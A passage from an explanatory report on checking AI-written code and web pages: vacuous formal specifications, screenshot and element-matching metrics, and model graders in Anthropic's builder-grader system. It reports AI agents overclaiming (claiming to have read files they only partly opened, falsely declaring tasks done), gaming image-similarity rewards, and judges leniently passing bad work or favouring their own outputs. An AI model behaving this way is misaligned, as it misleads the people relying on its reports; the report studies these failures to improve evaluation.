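Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a program could satisfy this by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. Requiring the output to contain the same values isn't quite enough either. For the input [5, 2, 5], the output [2, 5] is in order and contains both values, but one of the fives has disappeared. The specification also needs to require the same number of copies:

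for every value v, the number of times v appears in the output = the number of times v appears in the input.

Now only [2, 5, 5] passes. For a list of numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one correct output for each input. But if the shop sorts whole orders by price, two orders at the same price can still appear either way round, so the specification needs another condition if the older one should come first. The specification also doesn't limit running time, so a program proved to meet it could still be too slow for the checkout page.

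A proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification captures what the shop wanted. It also can't cover every part of the original requirement. The shop could prove that the total is always correct, or that the page never charges a customer twice for one order, but not that customers will find the page easy, because that depends on the customers.

### How much "verified" means when AI writes the code

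Writing proofs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it, and in 2025 they released several benchmarks for this. In the Vericoding benchmark, models receive a formal specification and must write code with a proof, while CLEVER and VERINA also test whether models can write the specification. Models were already improving quickly at the proofs. An older benchmark, DafnyBench, tests whether models can restore missing proof hints in programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% when the Vericoding study repeated the test with newer models. However, DafnyBench supplies the specification, so a high score doesn't show that a model can write one.

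A program can also pass verification with hardly any specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for three sets of short coding problems. On one set, HumanEval, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had proved basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about whether its answers were right.

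The example in the published prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was copying the pattern it had been given. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage, not the method itself. They propose an additional check, which takes less than a hundredth of a second, for a postcondition that refers to a condition defined in a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed, along with 2.7% and 2.3% of those in the other two sets. The check is crude because it rejects meaningful postconditions written directly into the program and accepts references to conditions that are always true.

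Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any program that fails this check. Of its verified programs in Rust, 11.48% on one benchmark and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the translation from Dafny to Rust were correct, those programs met specifications that didn't capture the task. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. The program can therefore return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and pass verification.

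If the same model writes the code and the specification, a mistake in one can carry over to the other. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) includes a category for specifications "misled" by the code. If a program has a bug and the model specifies what the program does instead of what it should do, the specification includes the bug and the proof succeeds, which makes the result close to a self-report.

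### Checking the specification itself

Vempaty and colleagues describe Post2Exe, which tests a specification by turning its postcondition into a program and running that program on correct and incorrect outputs. For the input [5, 2, 5], the sorting specification should accept [2, 5, 5] and reject both [2, 5] and the empty list. The shop's manager could supply such examples without being able to read the specification, but the check can only find gaps that the examples expose.

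Amster and colleagues instead compare the specification with the original request. In their tool, claimcheck, one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request. A second model then checks whether the translation means the same thing as the request. If the first model had already read "sort a list", it might describe the specification as sorting a list even when part of that requirement is missing.

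In one example, the request was to remove the first element from an array, but the specification described removing the last one. The first model correctly described the result as containing everything except the last element, and the second flagged the mismatch. The verifier could not have caught it, and the 182 faulty pairs of requests and Dafny specifications in the tool's benchmark all pass verification.

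The full benchmark has 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. Some faithful specifications are reworded so that a model can't score well just by noticing that someone has edited the text. On Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the faulty pairs and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. Those rates average 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts, and 88.9% when that model also got claimcheck's list of harmless rewordings and typical errors.

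On Lean, a language mathematicians use for proofs, the tool's average was also higher than that of the single model with the list. But the tool caught only 88.4% of the faulty statements, compared with the single model's 95.9%, so the single model is better there for someone who worries mainly about false accepts. In a variant where the second model also saw the specification, the tool's advantage nearly vanished with the strongest model tested, so the extra step may matter less as models improve. Many of the faults were deliberate edits to correct texts, and the mistakes models make on their own may be harder to spot.

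### When precision displaces what matters

Glinz rejects the rule that every quality requirement needs a number, partly because some measurements cost too much. To measure directly how much effort a program's portability saves, a company would have to move the program to a new platform, also rewrite it there from scratch, and compare the effort. Measuring only a few aspects costs less, but the developers may then neglect the others so badly that the product turns out worse than it would have been with no numbers. For example, the checkout team could reach its two-second goal by showing the delivery charge only after the customer has entered a card number. Microsoft similarly warns that without human judgement of what is useful, AI systems end up optimised for whatever is easiest to measure.

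Glinz would choose the form of each requirement by the risk of getting it wrong. A car buyer doesn't write into the contract that the car must have an engine, because both sides take this for granted. If the two sides know each other well, a general instruction or an example such as "as attractive as our competitor's page" may be enough. Glinz reserves full quantification for cases where failure is likely and would matter to an important customer or user.

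That advice makes sense for a shop that has worked with the same developer for years. It is harder to apply to AI agents, because the forms that take less effort depend on trusting whoever does the work to fill in the details. Many agents in OverclaimBench haven't earned that trust, because they claimed to have read every file after opening only some of them.

Gilb argues instead that every quality can be expressed in numbers. *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list*, Chalmers University's summary of principles from one of his books, says that "Bad numbers beat good words", because people can improve a poor number systematically. If an online shop meets its goal of loading a page in two seconds and customers still complain that it's slow, the shop knows that either the goal or the measurement is wrong. If the requirement is just "fast", people end up arguing about what the word means. Gilb also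 warns against choosing a scale because it is easy, and recommends the one that gives the most direct control over what people need.

This reply is convincing only if somebody later corrects the number. Until then, the developers are working towards a target that may be wrong, which is what worries Glinz. Gilb's specifications make corrections easier by recording where each level came from. In one of them, a figure of 20% is marked "intuitive guess", while another has a policy as its source. The shop could also label its two-second goal as a guess, and replace it once it knows how long customers will wait.

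## Checking that a web page matches its design

If a designer has drawn the shop's new checkout page and an AI agent has to build it, the objective is that the page should match the drawing. This is called design conformance. A program can check it by opening the finished page in a browser, taking a screenshot and comparing it with the design. But there are several ways to compare two images, and they often give different results for the same page.

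Suppose the design is 1440 pixels wide and 900 high. A photograph fills the bottom 400 rows, and above it is a 120 by 40 order button on a white background. One agent builds the page without the button. Another includes both elements but puts the photograph one pixel too low. The shop wants to reject the first page, because customers can't place an order on it, and accept the second, because nobody will notice the shift.

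### Comparing pixels

The simplest measure is the share of pixels that differ:

pixel difference = number of differing pixels ÷ total number of pixels

The page has 1,296,000 pixels. Leaving out the button changes at most 120 × 40 = 4,800 of them, or 0.37%, so the first page passes a test that allows a difference of 1%. The photograph covers 1440 × 400 = 576,000 pixels. After the shift, each of them shows what belonged one row higher, so up to 44% of the page can change and the second page fails. The test has produced a false accept and a false reject, and changing the threshold can't fix both, because any threshold high enough to pass the shifted photograph also passes the missing button.

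Mean absolute error (MAE) also takes into account how much each pixel differs. Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Figma2Code*, use it to score pages that models build from files made with Figma, a popular design program:

MAE = (|I₁ − Î₁| + |I₂ − Î₂| + … + |I_N − Î_N|) ÷ N

I and Î are the values of the same pixel in the two images, here from 0 for black to 1 for white, and N is the number of pixels. This measure gives the photograph a smaller error, since neighbouring rows of a photograph look alike. If the rows differ by 0.05 on average, the MAE is 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.022. If the button is 0.8 darker than the background, leaving it out gives an MAE of 0.8 × 0.0037 = 0.003. The harmless error in the photograph therefore still scores about seven times worse than the serious error of leaving out the button.

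Gui and colleagues found a systematic mismatch between MAE and human ratings, although they cite earlier work in which MAE correlated strongly with people's preferences. The error was large when a background changed from dark blue to white, even though people still found the pages similar. It could also stay small when content was missing or misplaced, if the background had a similar colour. MAE is therefore most useful once the large areas of colour are right.

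Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, often 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) ÷ ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of brightness within each. The covariance σ₁₂ is high if the windows get lighter and darker in the same places, and c and d are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

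Where the button should be, a plain patch with a brightness of 0.2 is compared with white, which has a brightness of 1, giving a score of about 0.38. But windows that touch the button make up only half a percent of the page, so the average stays above 0.99. If the shifted photograph shows a clear sky, the score would barely drop, but if it shows gravel, many windows could score close to zero. Programs usually calculate SSIM on greyscale images, so replacing a red button with an equally bright green one doesn't change the score.

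### Comparing images as a whole

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if both point in the same direction. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for this task built from real web pages, used CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. Before encoding a screenshot, the benchmark painted over the text and resized the image to a square.

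The version of CLIP they used takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size the photograph has moved by only a quarter of a pixel, so the score hardly changes, as the shop wants. But the button has shrunk to about 19 by 10 pixels, so its absence may hardly change the score either. Gui and colleagues chose a different encoder, DINOv2, because CLIP's training on captions favours the general content of an image over details of layout.

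### Matching the elements

Si and colleagues also compared the pages piece by piece. A program finds the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs them up so that the overall similarity of their text is as high as possible. It then calculates four scores:

- **Block match** is the total area of the paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks in both images. Missing blocks lower it, and so do invented ones.
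- **Text** is twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by the total number of characters in both.
- **Position** is 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the blocks' centres as fractions of the page's width and height.
- **Colour** compares the colour of the text in the two blocks, using a standard formula (CIEDE2000) that approximates how different two colours look to people.

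The last three are averages over all pairs. If the design reads "Total: £25" and the page reads "Total: £75", nine of the ten characters match, so the text score for that block is 0.9. With 30 blocks on the page, the wrong price lowers the average by a third of a percentage point.

The missing button also has little effect on the score. Suppose the text blocks in the design cover 60,000 pixels and the button's label covers 1,600 of them. Block match is then 116,800 ÷ 118,400, or 98.6%. But the program can report which block it couldn't pair, and "no match for 'Place order'" is much more useful to a developer than 98.6%.

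### Checking values against the design file

A design file contains more than a picture. It may specify that the button has 16 pixels of padding (the space between its label and its edge) and a font weight of 600. The browser, for its part, can report the computed value of each property, which is the value it arrives at after applying all the page's style rules. A program can compare the two:

| Property of the button | Design file | Browser | Result |
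|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 120 px | 120 px | Pass |
| Padding, left and right | 16 px | 12 px | Fail |
| Font weight | 600 | 500 | Fail |
| Background colour | #1A5FB4 | #1A5FB4 | Pass |

These checks can find errors that no screenshot shows. If the button has a fixed width and a centred label, the wrong padding is invisible until someone translates the label into a language with longer words.

The program first has to match each element on the page to its counterpart in the design file, and the file may not state the value being checked. Figma stores padding only for elements that use its Auto Layout feature, and 32% of the designs that Gui and colleagues collected don't use it. For those, someone has to work out the padding from coordinates. A correct computed value also doesn't guarantee the right appearance. If a font fails to load, the browser still reports the font the page specifies,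 while the visitor sees a substitute.

People can run the same kind of check by eye. In *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2026), engineers at the social media company Xiaohongshu compared four generated app screens with their Figma designs, using a checklist of layout, spacing, size, colour, corner radius and font. Each screen's score was the share of items it passed, and the scores ranged from 83% to 89%. On a screen for searching emoji, 4 of 36 checks failed, including the colour of the close button and the spacing between rows. These failures identify what to fix, which an SSIM of 0.97 does not. But every item counts the same, so a screen with one broken essential control could score higher than one with four slightly wrong colours.

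The table below shows how the measures respond to five errors on the checkout page.

| Error | Pixel difference (1% allowed) | Average SSIM | CLIP similarity | Element matching | Computed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button missing | Passes | Barely falls | Barely falls | Lists the label as unmatched | Fails, no such element |
| Photograph one pixel low | Can fail | Depends on the photograph | Barely falls | No change, unless it contains text | Reports one pixel |
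| £75 instead of £25 | Passes | Barely falls | No change, text painted over | Lowers one text score | Fails only if text is checked |
| Button green, not an equally bright red | Passes | No change on greyscale | May fall slightly | No change, only text colour counts | Fails |
| Button does nothing when clicked | Passes | No change | No change | No change | No change |

### Whether the scores agree with people

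Si and colleagues tested their automatic scores against human judgement. In each comparison, five people saw two pages generated from one of 100 designs and chose the one more similar to the original. A statistical model that used the differences in the scores predicted the majority's choice in 79.9% of the held-out comparisons. Position and block match had the most weight, followed by CLIP and colour. Text accuracy had a negative weight, so with the other scores equal, the page with the more accurate text was slightly less likely to be chosen. Si and colleagues conclude that people look at layout and colour and tend to skip the details, and they warn against treating human preference as the final standard.

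*DOne* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger disagreement when it compared four ways of turning a screenshot into a web page. S2C asks a model for the code, and CoT2C asks it to reason first. DCGen cuts the screenshot into pieces, generates code for each and combines the results. The paper's own system, also called DOne, uses trained detectors to find the page's regions, icons and pictures before a model writes the code. For each of 50 pages, twenty developers and designers saw all four results in random order, without the names of the methods, and picked the one that best replicated the original.

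| Method | CLIP similarity | Block match | Colour | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOne | 0.671 | 0.309 | 0.461 | 58.6% |
| CoT2C | 0.608 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 23.3% |
| S2C | 0.613 | 0.294 | 0.051 | 15.5% |
| DCGen | 0.633 | 0.323 | 0.061 | 2.6% |

The automatic scores in the table are for pages generated with Qwen-VL-Max, but DCGen also came second on CLIP with the two other models tested. It had the highest block match of the four methods but received almost no votes. Huang and colleagues explain that DCGen put generic placeholders in the right places, which is enough for a good block match. Participants said its pages had distorted icons and misaligned elements.

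The vote exaggerates the gap because people could choose only the best page, so a method that always came second would get no votes. Still, if CLIP similarity tracked what people notice, DCGen should have got more votes than the two methods it beat on that score. Instead, those methods got six and nine times as many votes as DCGen.

CLIP also seems to make large differences look small. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score pages from Si and colleagues' benchmark for similarity, and counted a page as correct if it scored at least 80 out of 100. GPT-5 passed on 89.7% of the pages and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 41.9%, but their CLIP scores were 81.6 and 77.8.

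A model judge seems more reliable for ranking models than for scoring individual pages. On 80 difficult pages, the judge ranked the models in the same order as people did. Its scores for individual pages correlated with human ratings at only 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A shop could reasonably use such a judge to choose between two agents, but should be more careful about using it to approve a particular checkout page.

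### Giving the measurements to the agent

An agent that builds a web page can take a screenshot and decide that the page matches the design. That verdict is still a self-report, but looking at the screenshot does help the agent improve the page. Yang and colleagues trained a model, UI2Code^N, to revise its code repeatedly, each time using the design, its current code and a screenshot of the result. On real web pages, the share judged correct rose from 66% after one round to 74% after five. On simpler synthetic pages, it rose from 92% to 97% in the second round and then stopped improving.

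Revising a page can also make it worse or change nothing. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models an imperfect page to improve and had a judge compare the result with the starting point. GPT-5 improved 85% of the real pages, but GPT-4o improved only 26%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but the agent still needs a rule for when to discard its changes. During training, UI2Code^N got no reward for a revision that scored lower than the previous version. An agent could follow a similar rule when building pages, keeping a new version only if the measured difference between the page and its design has gone down.

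UI2Code^N still has to spot the differences by comparing images. A measuring program could give an agent a number and a map of errors, so it wouldn't have to rely on its own impression. For the first checkout page, the map would show a solid 120 by 40 rectangle where the button should be, and the program could also report that it found no match for "Place order". For the second, the map would show thin lines along the outlines in the photograph, a typical sign of a small shift. The agent could use this information to find what needs fixing, and the program's measurements would determine when the work is finished.

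The map also suggests a better pixel test. If the program divides the changed pixels in each element by that element's area instead of the page's, the measured change for the missing button rises from 0.37% to as much as 100%. If it also tries moving each element by a pixel or two before comparing, the shifted photograph passes. The shop then has to decide how large a shift it will accept.

Once the agent works towards a number, however, Goodhart's law applies. The easiest way to get a pixel difference of zero is to display the design as one large picture, with no working buttons. Computed-value checks would catch this, since the page would contain none of the expected elements. Subtler problems are harder to rule out. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with CLIP similarity as the reward, it got worse at building pages on both benchmarks they checked. It improved when they used their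 own reward, which is based on comparing candidate pages with each other. They also checked whether the improved model was simply pinning elements to fixed coordinates, and found that the share of such elements had fallen from 0.7% to 0.5%.

*A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 systems and identifies this kind of gaming as the central obstacle for systems trained by reinforcement learning. One remedy it describes is to give no reward to code that fails to produce a page.

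### What a matching screenshot leaves out

A screenshot shows the page at only one size. A page that matches the design perfectly at 1440 pixels could run off the edge of a phone screen, and half the shop's customers may be on phones. Gui and colleagues therefore also inspect the code. They count how often it uses relative sizes, such as half the width of the screen, and how often it fixes elements at absolute coordinates. To measure maintainability, they count tags for specific kinds of element, such as headers and buttons, and one-off values used in place of the project's standard sizes and colours.

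A page's visual similarity to its design was often a poor guide to the quality of its code. Among ten models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5 produced the pages most similar to the designs, as measured by embeddings, but 37.7% of its style settings were one-off values. Llama 4 Scout had one of the lowest similarity scores but some of the cleanest code, with 0.9% one-off values. The most extreme case was a plugin that converts Figma files by fixed rules. In a comparison of methods, it had by far the lowest pixel error, 0.12 against 0.19 for the runner-up, but it fixed 58% of positioned elements at absolute coordinates and used no relative units, so its pages could hardly adapt to other screens.

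These counts are proxies too. When Gui and colleagues gave a model only the picture of the design, its code used more relative units than with any other method and almost no absolute positioning, both good signs. But it had no rules for different screen sizes and used the browser's flexible layout tools in only about 0.5% of the places where it could have. A more direct test is to open the page at several widths and look for text that is cut off or elements that overlap. If the designer has drawn a phone version, the program can compare the page with that as well.

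A screenshot also shows the page at only one moment, so it can't show what happens when a customer clicks the button, enters an invalid postcode or has a name three times as long as the one in the design. Zhang and colleagues report that pages with CLIP scores between 0.71 and 0.79 performed only 20% to 52% of the required interactions correctly. Testing these interactions requires a program that clicks through the page and checks the result.

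Every family of measures in the survey has a blind spot of this kind:

| What the measure compares | Blind spot |
|---|---|
| Screenshot and design | Structure and maintainability of the code |
| Structure of the code and a reference | Valid code written in a different way |
| Results of running the code and its tests | Appearance |
| Behaviour of the page in use | Needs software that can operate the page |
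| Page and a rubric, by a model or person | Hard to reproduce |

A page can look exactly like its design and still have accessibility faults. If something looks like a button but the code describes it as a plain box, a blind customer's screen reader may never announce it as something to press. Automatic checkers find many such faults in the code, but Zhang and colleagues cite work on repairing pages in which a third of the violations could be found only by looking at the page. Repair tools in the survey removed between about half and nearly all of the violations reported to them, so many of these faults can be fixed once someone makes accessibility a requirement.

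Finally, the design itself may be wrong. If the designer typed "Chekout" or chose pale grey text that many people can't read, an exact copy gets full marks and an agent that corrects the mistake loses some. Si and colleagues found signs that this matters in practice when they showed people original web pages next to versions generated by GPT-4V, without saying which was which. People judged the generated page to be better designed in 64% of cases, although only 49% of the generated pages were similar enough to replace the original. A conformance test counts those improvements as errors. For the shop, it is sensible for the agent either to build "Chekout" as drawn and report the spelling to the designer, or to correct it and list the change, so that somebody with authority over the design decides which version is right.

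## Grading whether a design is good

A conformance test compares the page with a drawing, but often no drawing exists. The shop's owner may just ask an AI agent for a beautiful website. Someone then has to judge, without a reference image or a list of correct values, whether the agent's first attempt is good enough.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran of a system that automates this decision. One agent builds a web page and another grades it, and both run on Anthropic's model Claude. Rajasekaran separated the two jobs because agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it mediocre. Tests can often expose a similar problem in coding agents, which falsely claim to have finished a task, but no test can show that a layout is dull.

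### From "beautiful" to four criteria

Rajasekaran found "Is this design beautiful?" hard to answer consistently, and asked instead whether the page follows a set of written principles:

| Criterion | What the grader looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with its own mood | Higher |
| Originality | Deliberate choices; unmodified templates and typical AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards, fail | Higher |
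| Craft | Consistent spacing, harmonious colours, readable contrast, a clear hierarchy of text sizes | Lower |
| Functionality | Visitors can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing | Lower |

The weights reflect where Claude was weak. It already did well on craft and functionality, but its designs were often bland.

Weights can change which page wins. Suppose a plain page scores 6, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 on the four criteria, and a more adventurous one scores 7, 7, 6 and 7. With equal weights, the plain page wins 7.0 to 6.75. If the first two criteria count for 35% each and the others for 15% each, the adventurous page wins 6.85 to 6.2. Those weights are useful for encouraging a builder that takes too few risks. But a shop would probably want the opposite weights for a checkout page, where customers mainly want to pay and leave.

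Rajasekaran then calibrated the grader by giving it example designs with detailed breakdowns of their scores. This brought its judgement closer to Rajasekaran's own preferences and made its scores drift less from one round to the next.

### Building and grading in rounds

In each round, the grader opens the live page in a browser, navigates it and takes screenshots. It scores the page on each criterion and writes a critique. The builder reads the critique and either refines the page or starts again with a different look. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. In one run, for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished dark page, much as Rajasekaran had expected. In the tenth round, the builder replaced it with a three-dimensional room where paintings hung on the walls and visitors moved between galleries through doorways.

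Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version of the page to the last one. A system that keeps only the last version would discard the better one.

Anthropic reports that the wording of the criteria also influenced the designs, and that phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" made pages look more alike. The builder and the grader both had the criteria in their prompts, so the wording guided the building as well as the grading. Even before any feedback, the first version was noticeably better than a page built without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the builder what was wanted, which takes almost no effort.

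### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

Rajasekaran extended the system to whole applications by adding a third agent, a planner. It expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. The builder then worked on one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it proposed what it would build and how to verify the result. The grader reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. One such agreement, or "sprint contract", covered the level editor of a program for making video games and had 27 criteria.

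When the builder finished a feature, the grader tried it out and scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and the whole stage failed if any score fell below its minimum, however high the others were.

An average score can hide such failures. In *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models each built 70 applications three times. Before the models started, people decided which tasks were essential and which criteria were mandatory. An essential task passed only if it met every mandatory criterion and at least 80% of all its criteria. The average task score was 87.7%, but only 51.5% of the applications ran and passed every essential task. In a separate set of problems, one financial dashboard scored 90.5% even though it changed a negative transfer amount to a positive one and let the transfer reach the confirmation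 screen.

Requiring an application to pass every mandatory criterion also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an application meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect application with 27 mandatory criteria passes about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Qiao and colleagues' model judge agreed with people on 83.5% of criteria, so it probably failed some criteria that the applications met.

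In Anthropic's system, the builder proposes its own test and only another copy of Claude can object. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) describes a similar procedure applied to five tasks. In one review, the grader noticed that the plan for a blog post left out a chart. In another, the agents still disagreed after three rounds, and the software went ahead with the builder's plan. A person should settle such disagreements if the contract is meant to hold the builder to account.

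### One run with a grader and one without

Rajasekaran gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked right at first, but in play mode the characters did not respond to input. The full system took six hours and cost $200. It planned 16 features, and its game was playable, although the character overlapped a platform and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

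The grader's bug reports were specific enough to act on. One described a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. But early versions of the grader found real problems, rated them as minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read the logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the grader's instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading was reasonable. Even then, bugs remained in features that the grader hadn't tested thoroughly.

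This is one author's judgement of a few runs. Rajasekaran knew which system had made each program, and there was no blind comparison. The full system also had a planner, design guidance and a much larger budget, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the grader. The same $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, and one of those might have worked. Qiao and colleagues found that when a model built the same application three times, it succeeded at least once and failed at least once in 48.6% of cases on average. The unresponsive controls are still better evidence than Rajasekaran's remarks about polish, because anyone can press a key and see whether the character moves.

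The grader's value also depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the feature-by-feature stages and moved grading to the end of the build. Anthropic reports that the grader became unnecessary overhead for tasks the model could do reliably alone. It still helped on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the grader found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But Claude can't hear, so its feedback on the music's quality was less useful. More capable models have come out since, so fewer tasks probably need a grader now.

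### Whose taste the grader measures

Researchers usually validate a model judge by checking that its scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this assumes the human scores are sound, even though studies often define criteria vaguely or collect judgements inconsistently. For one widely used set of news summaries, people judged fluency by comparing several summaries at once. Later studies asked models to rate each summary separately, on different scales and with different definitions of fluency, then compared the results with the original human scores.

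There may be no single human standard of good design for a test to match. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, asked 20 professional designers to choose the better screen in 600 pairs of app screens. Two designers agreed 62.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and close to chance for login screens and media players. The designers disagreed about how much information a screen should hold, whether dark colours look premium, and whether large pictures add warmth or get in the way.

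A grader fitted to the average designer will therefore often be wrong about a particular one. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's preferences better than a model trained on 20 times as much pooled data. Calibrating a grader to one person, as Rajasekaran did, makes sense if the goal is to please that person. If the shop wants a site its customers like, it has to calibrate the grader on customers' choices.

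A detailed critique doesn't show that a grader has judged well, either. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that a plausible explanation gives a grader only face validity, meaning that its results look right. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify specific faults by showing them web pages alongside deliberately damaged versions, for example with the spacing spoiled. The best model, Claude Opus 5, picked out the damaged version about 91% of the time, but it correctly identified the version, the kind of fault and the exact location together in only 24.7% of cases.

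Scores for single pages were even less sensitive to damage. Seven leading models' ratings of undamaged pages correlated moderately with professional designers' ratings (0.50 to 0.57). But when two of these models scored the damaged pages, one gave 83.5% of them the same overall score as the undamaged versions, and the other 86.4%. A builder relying on such a score would usually get no signal that it had made a page worse.

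Wrong critiques can make repairs less successful. Deng and colleagues had three models repair damaged pages with and without their own diagnosis. A correct diagnosis raised the share of successful repairs by 9 to 24 percentage points. A wrong diagnosis helped less, and its effect varied by model. Kimi-K3's success rate was 17.5 points lower with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

### Leniency and self-preference

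Anthropic's early grader was lenient, as model judges commonly are. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate computers and found that every judge's most frequent error was accepting an incomplete task as a success. False accepts outnumbered false rejects three to one overall, and about two to one among the strongest judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) likewise found that judges recognise good work but often miss bad work, and that majority voting doesn't solve this.

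Better instructions can make a judge stricter, which supports Rajasekaran's view that a separate grader is easier to correct than a builder. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Accuracy stayed similar, so the prompts mostly changed which way the judges erred. The shop would need to check whether a stricter grader has started rejecting pages that people consider good.

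Judges may also prefer their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each without being told who wrote them. A model's own answer may have been better, so the researchers compared the rank it gave that answer with the rank the other seven models gave it. All eight favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference appeared both with and without a rubric.

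Language models used as judges can favour their own outputs even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it. Many also favoured outputs from models in their own family. Using a panel of judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

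*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) likewise found self-preference in every image-reading judge it tested. But some judges in the study by Pombal and colleagues showed none, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own model family among answers from three models.

In a system like Anthropic's, where the same model builds and grades, a constant bias would raise every version's score equally. It could let a page pass too early, but it wouldn't change which version ranked highest. Shared taste is harder to correct. If Claude favors the look it produces by default, the builder will keep producing it and the grader will keep approving it. Rajasekaran's rule against purple gradients deals with one such habit, but a person had to notice the habit first.

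### Testing the judge itself

In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge more directly. They trained models to write code for infographics, posters and dashboards, and had to score the results without a correct design for reference. For each of 300 requests, their software wrote a checklist averaging 36 yes-or-no questions about content, layout and style. One question was whether any of three numbered items overlap.

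The judge has to cite the part of the image that supports each answer. If it can't, it must answer "unclear", which counts as a fail. Some questions still depend heavily on taste. Five of them ask whether the colour, typography or another aspect is already so good that a designer taking over the page would change nothing.

Gao and colleagues then asked people two questions. The first was whether they would make the same decisions as the judge. Three people answered each of 150 sampled checklist questions, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 93.3% of the cases where the majority said yes or no. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement.

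The second was whether the total score predicts which design people prefer. A judge could answer every question correctly and still fail this test if the checklist left out what people care about. The researchers showed people pairs of designs made for the same request, without the scores or system names. People preferred the higher-scoring design 80.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The result depended heavily on how far apart the scores were. The table also shows a separate test of the similarity measures from Design2Code, the benchmark for copying web pages.

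| Difference in score, as a share of the scale | Agreement with AesCode's checklist score | Agreement with Design2Code's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 66.7% | 44.7% |
| 5% to 15% | 80.0% | 66.8% |
| Over 15% | 93.8% | 82.5% |

Design2Code's measures did worse, but people were judging how polished the pages looked, and those measures were built to detect similarity to an original.

Successive versions of one page may well have similar scores, and even with AesCode's scoring, people preferred the higher-scoring design only about two times in three when the scores differed by less than 5%. If Anthropic's grader is no more precise, it isn't surprising that Rajasekaran sometimes liked a middle version best. The shop could use a grader to discard versions that score far below the others, then show the rest to the owner or a few customers in random order, without the scores.

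## Testing whether a software bug is fixed

A bug fix should be easier to judge than a design, because anyone can run the program and see whether the fault is gone. If the shop's checkout page rejects postcodes that contain a space, a developer can enter one before and after the fix and compare the results. Since 2023, researchers have used tests like this to measure how well AI systems repair software. Several groups have audited these tests, so there is good evidence on how often they give the wrong result.

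### How "resolved" became a set of hidden tests

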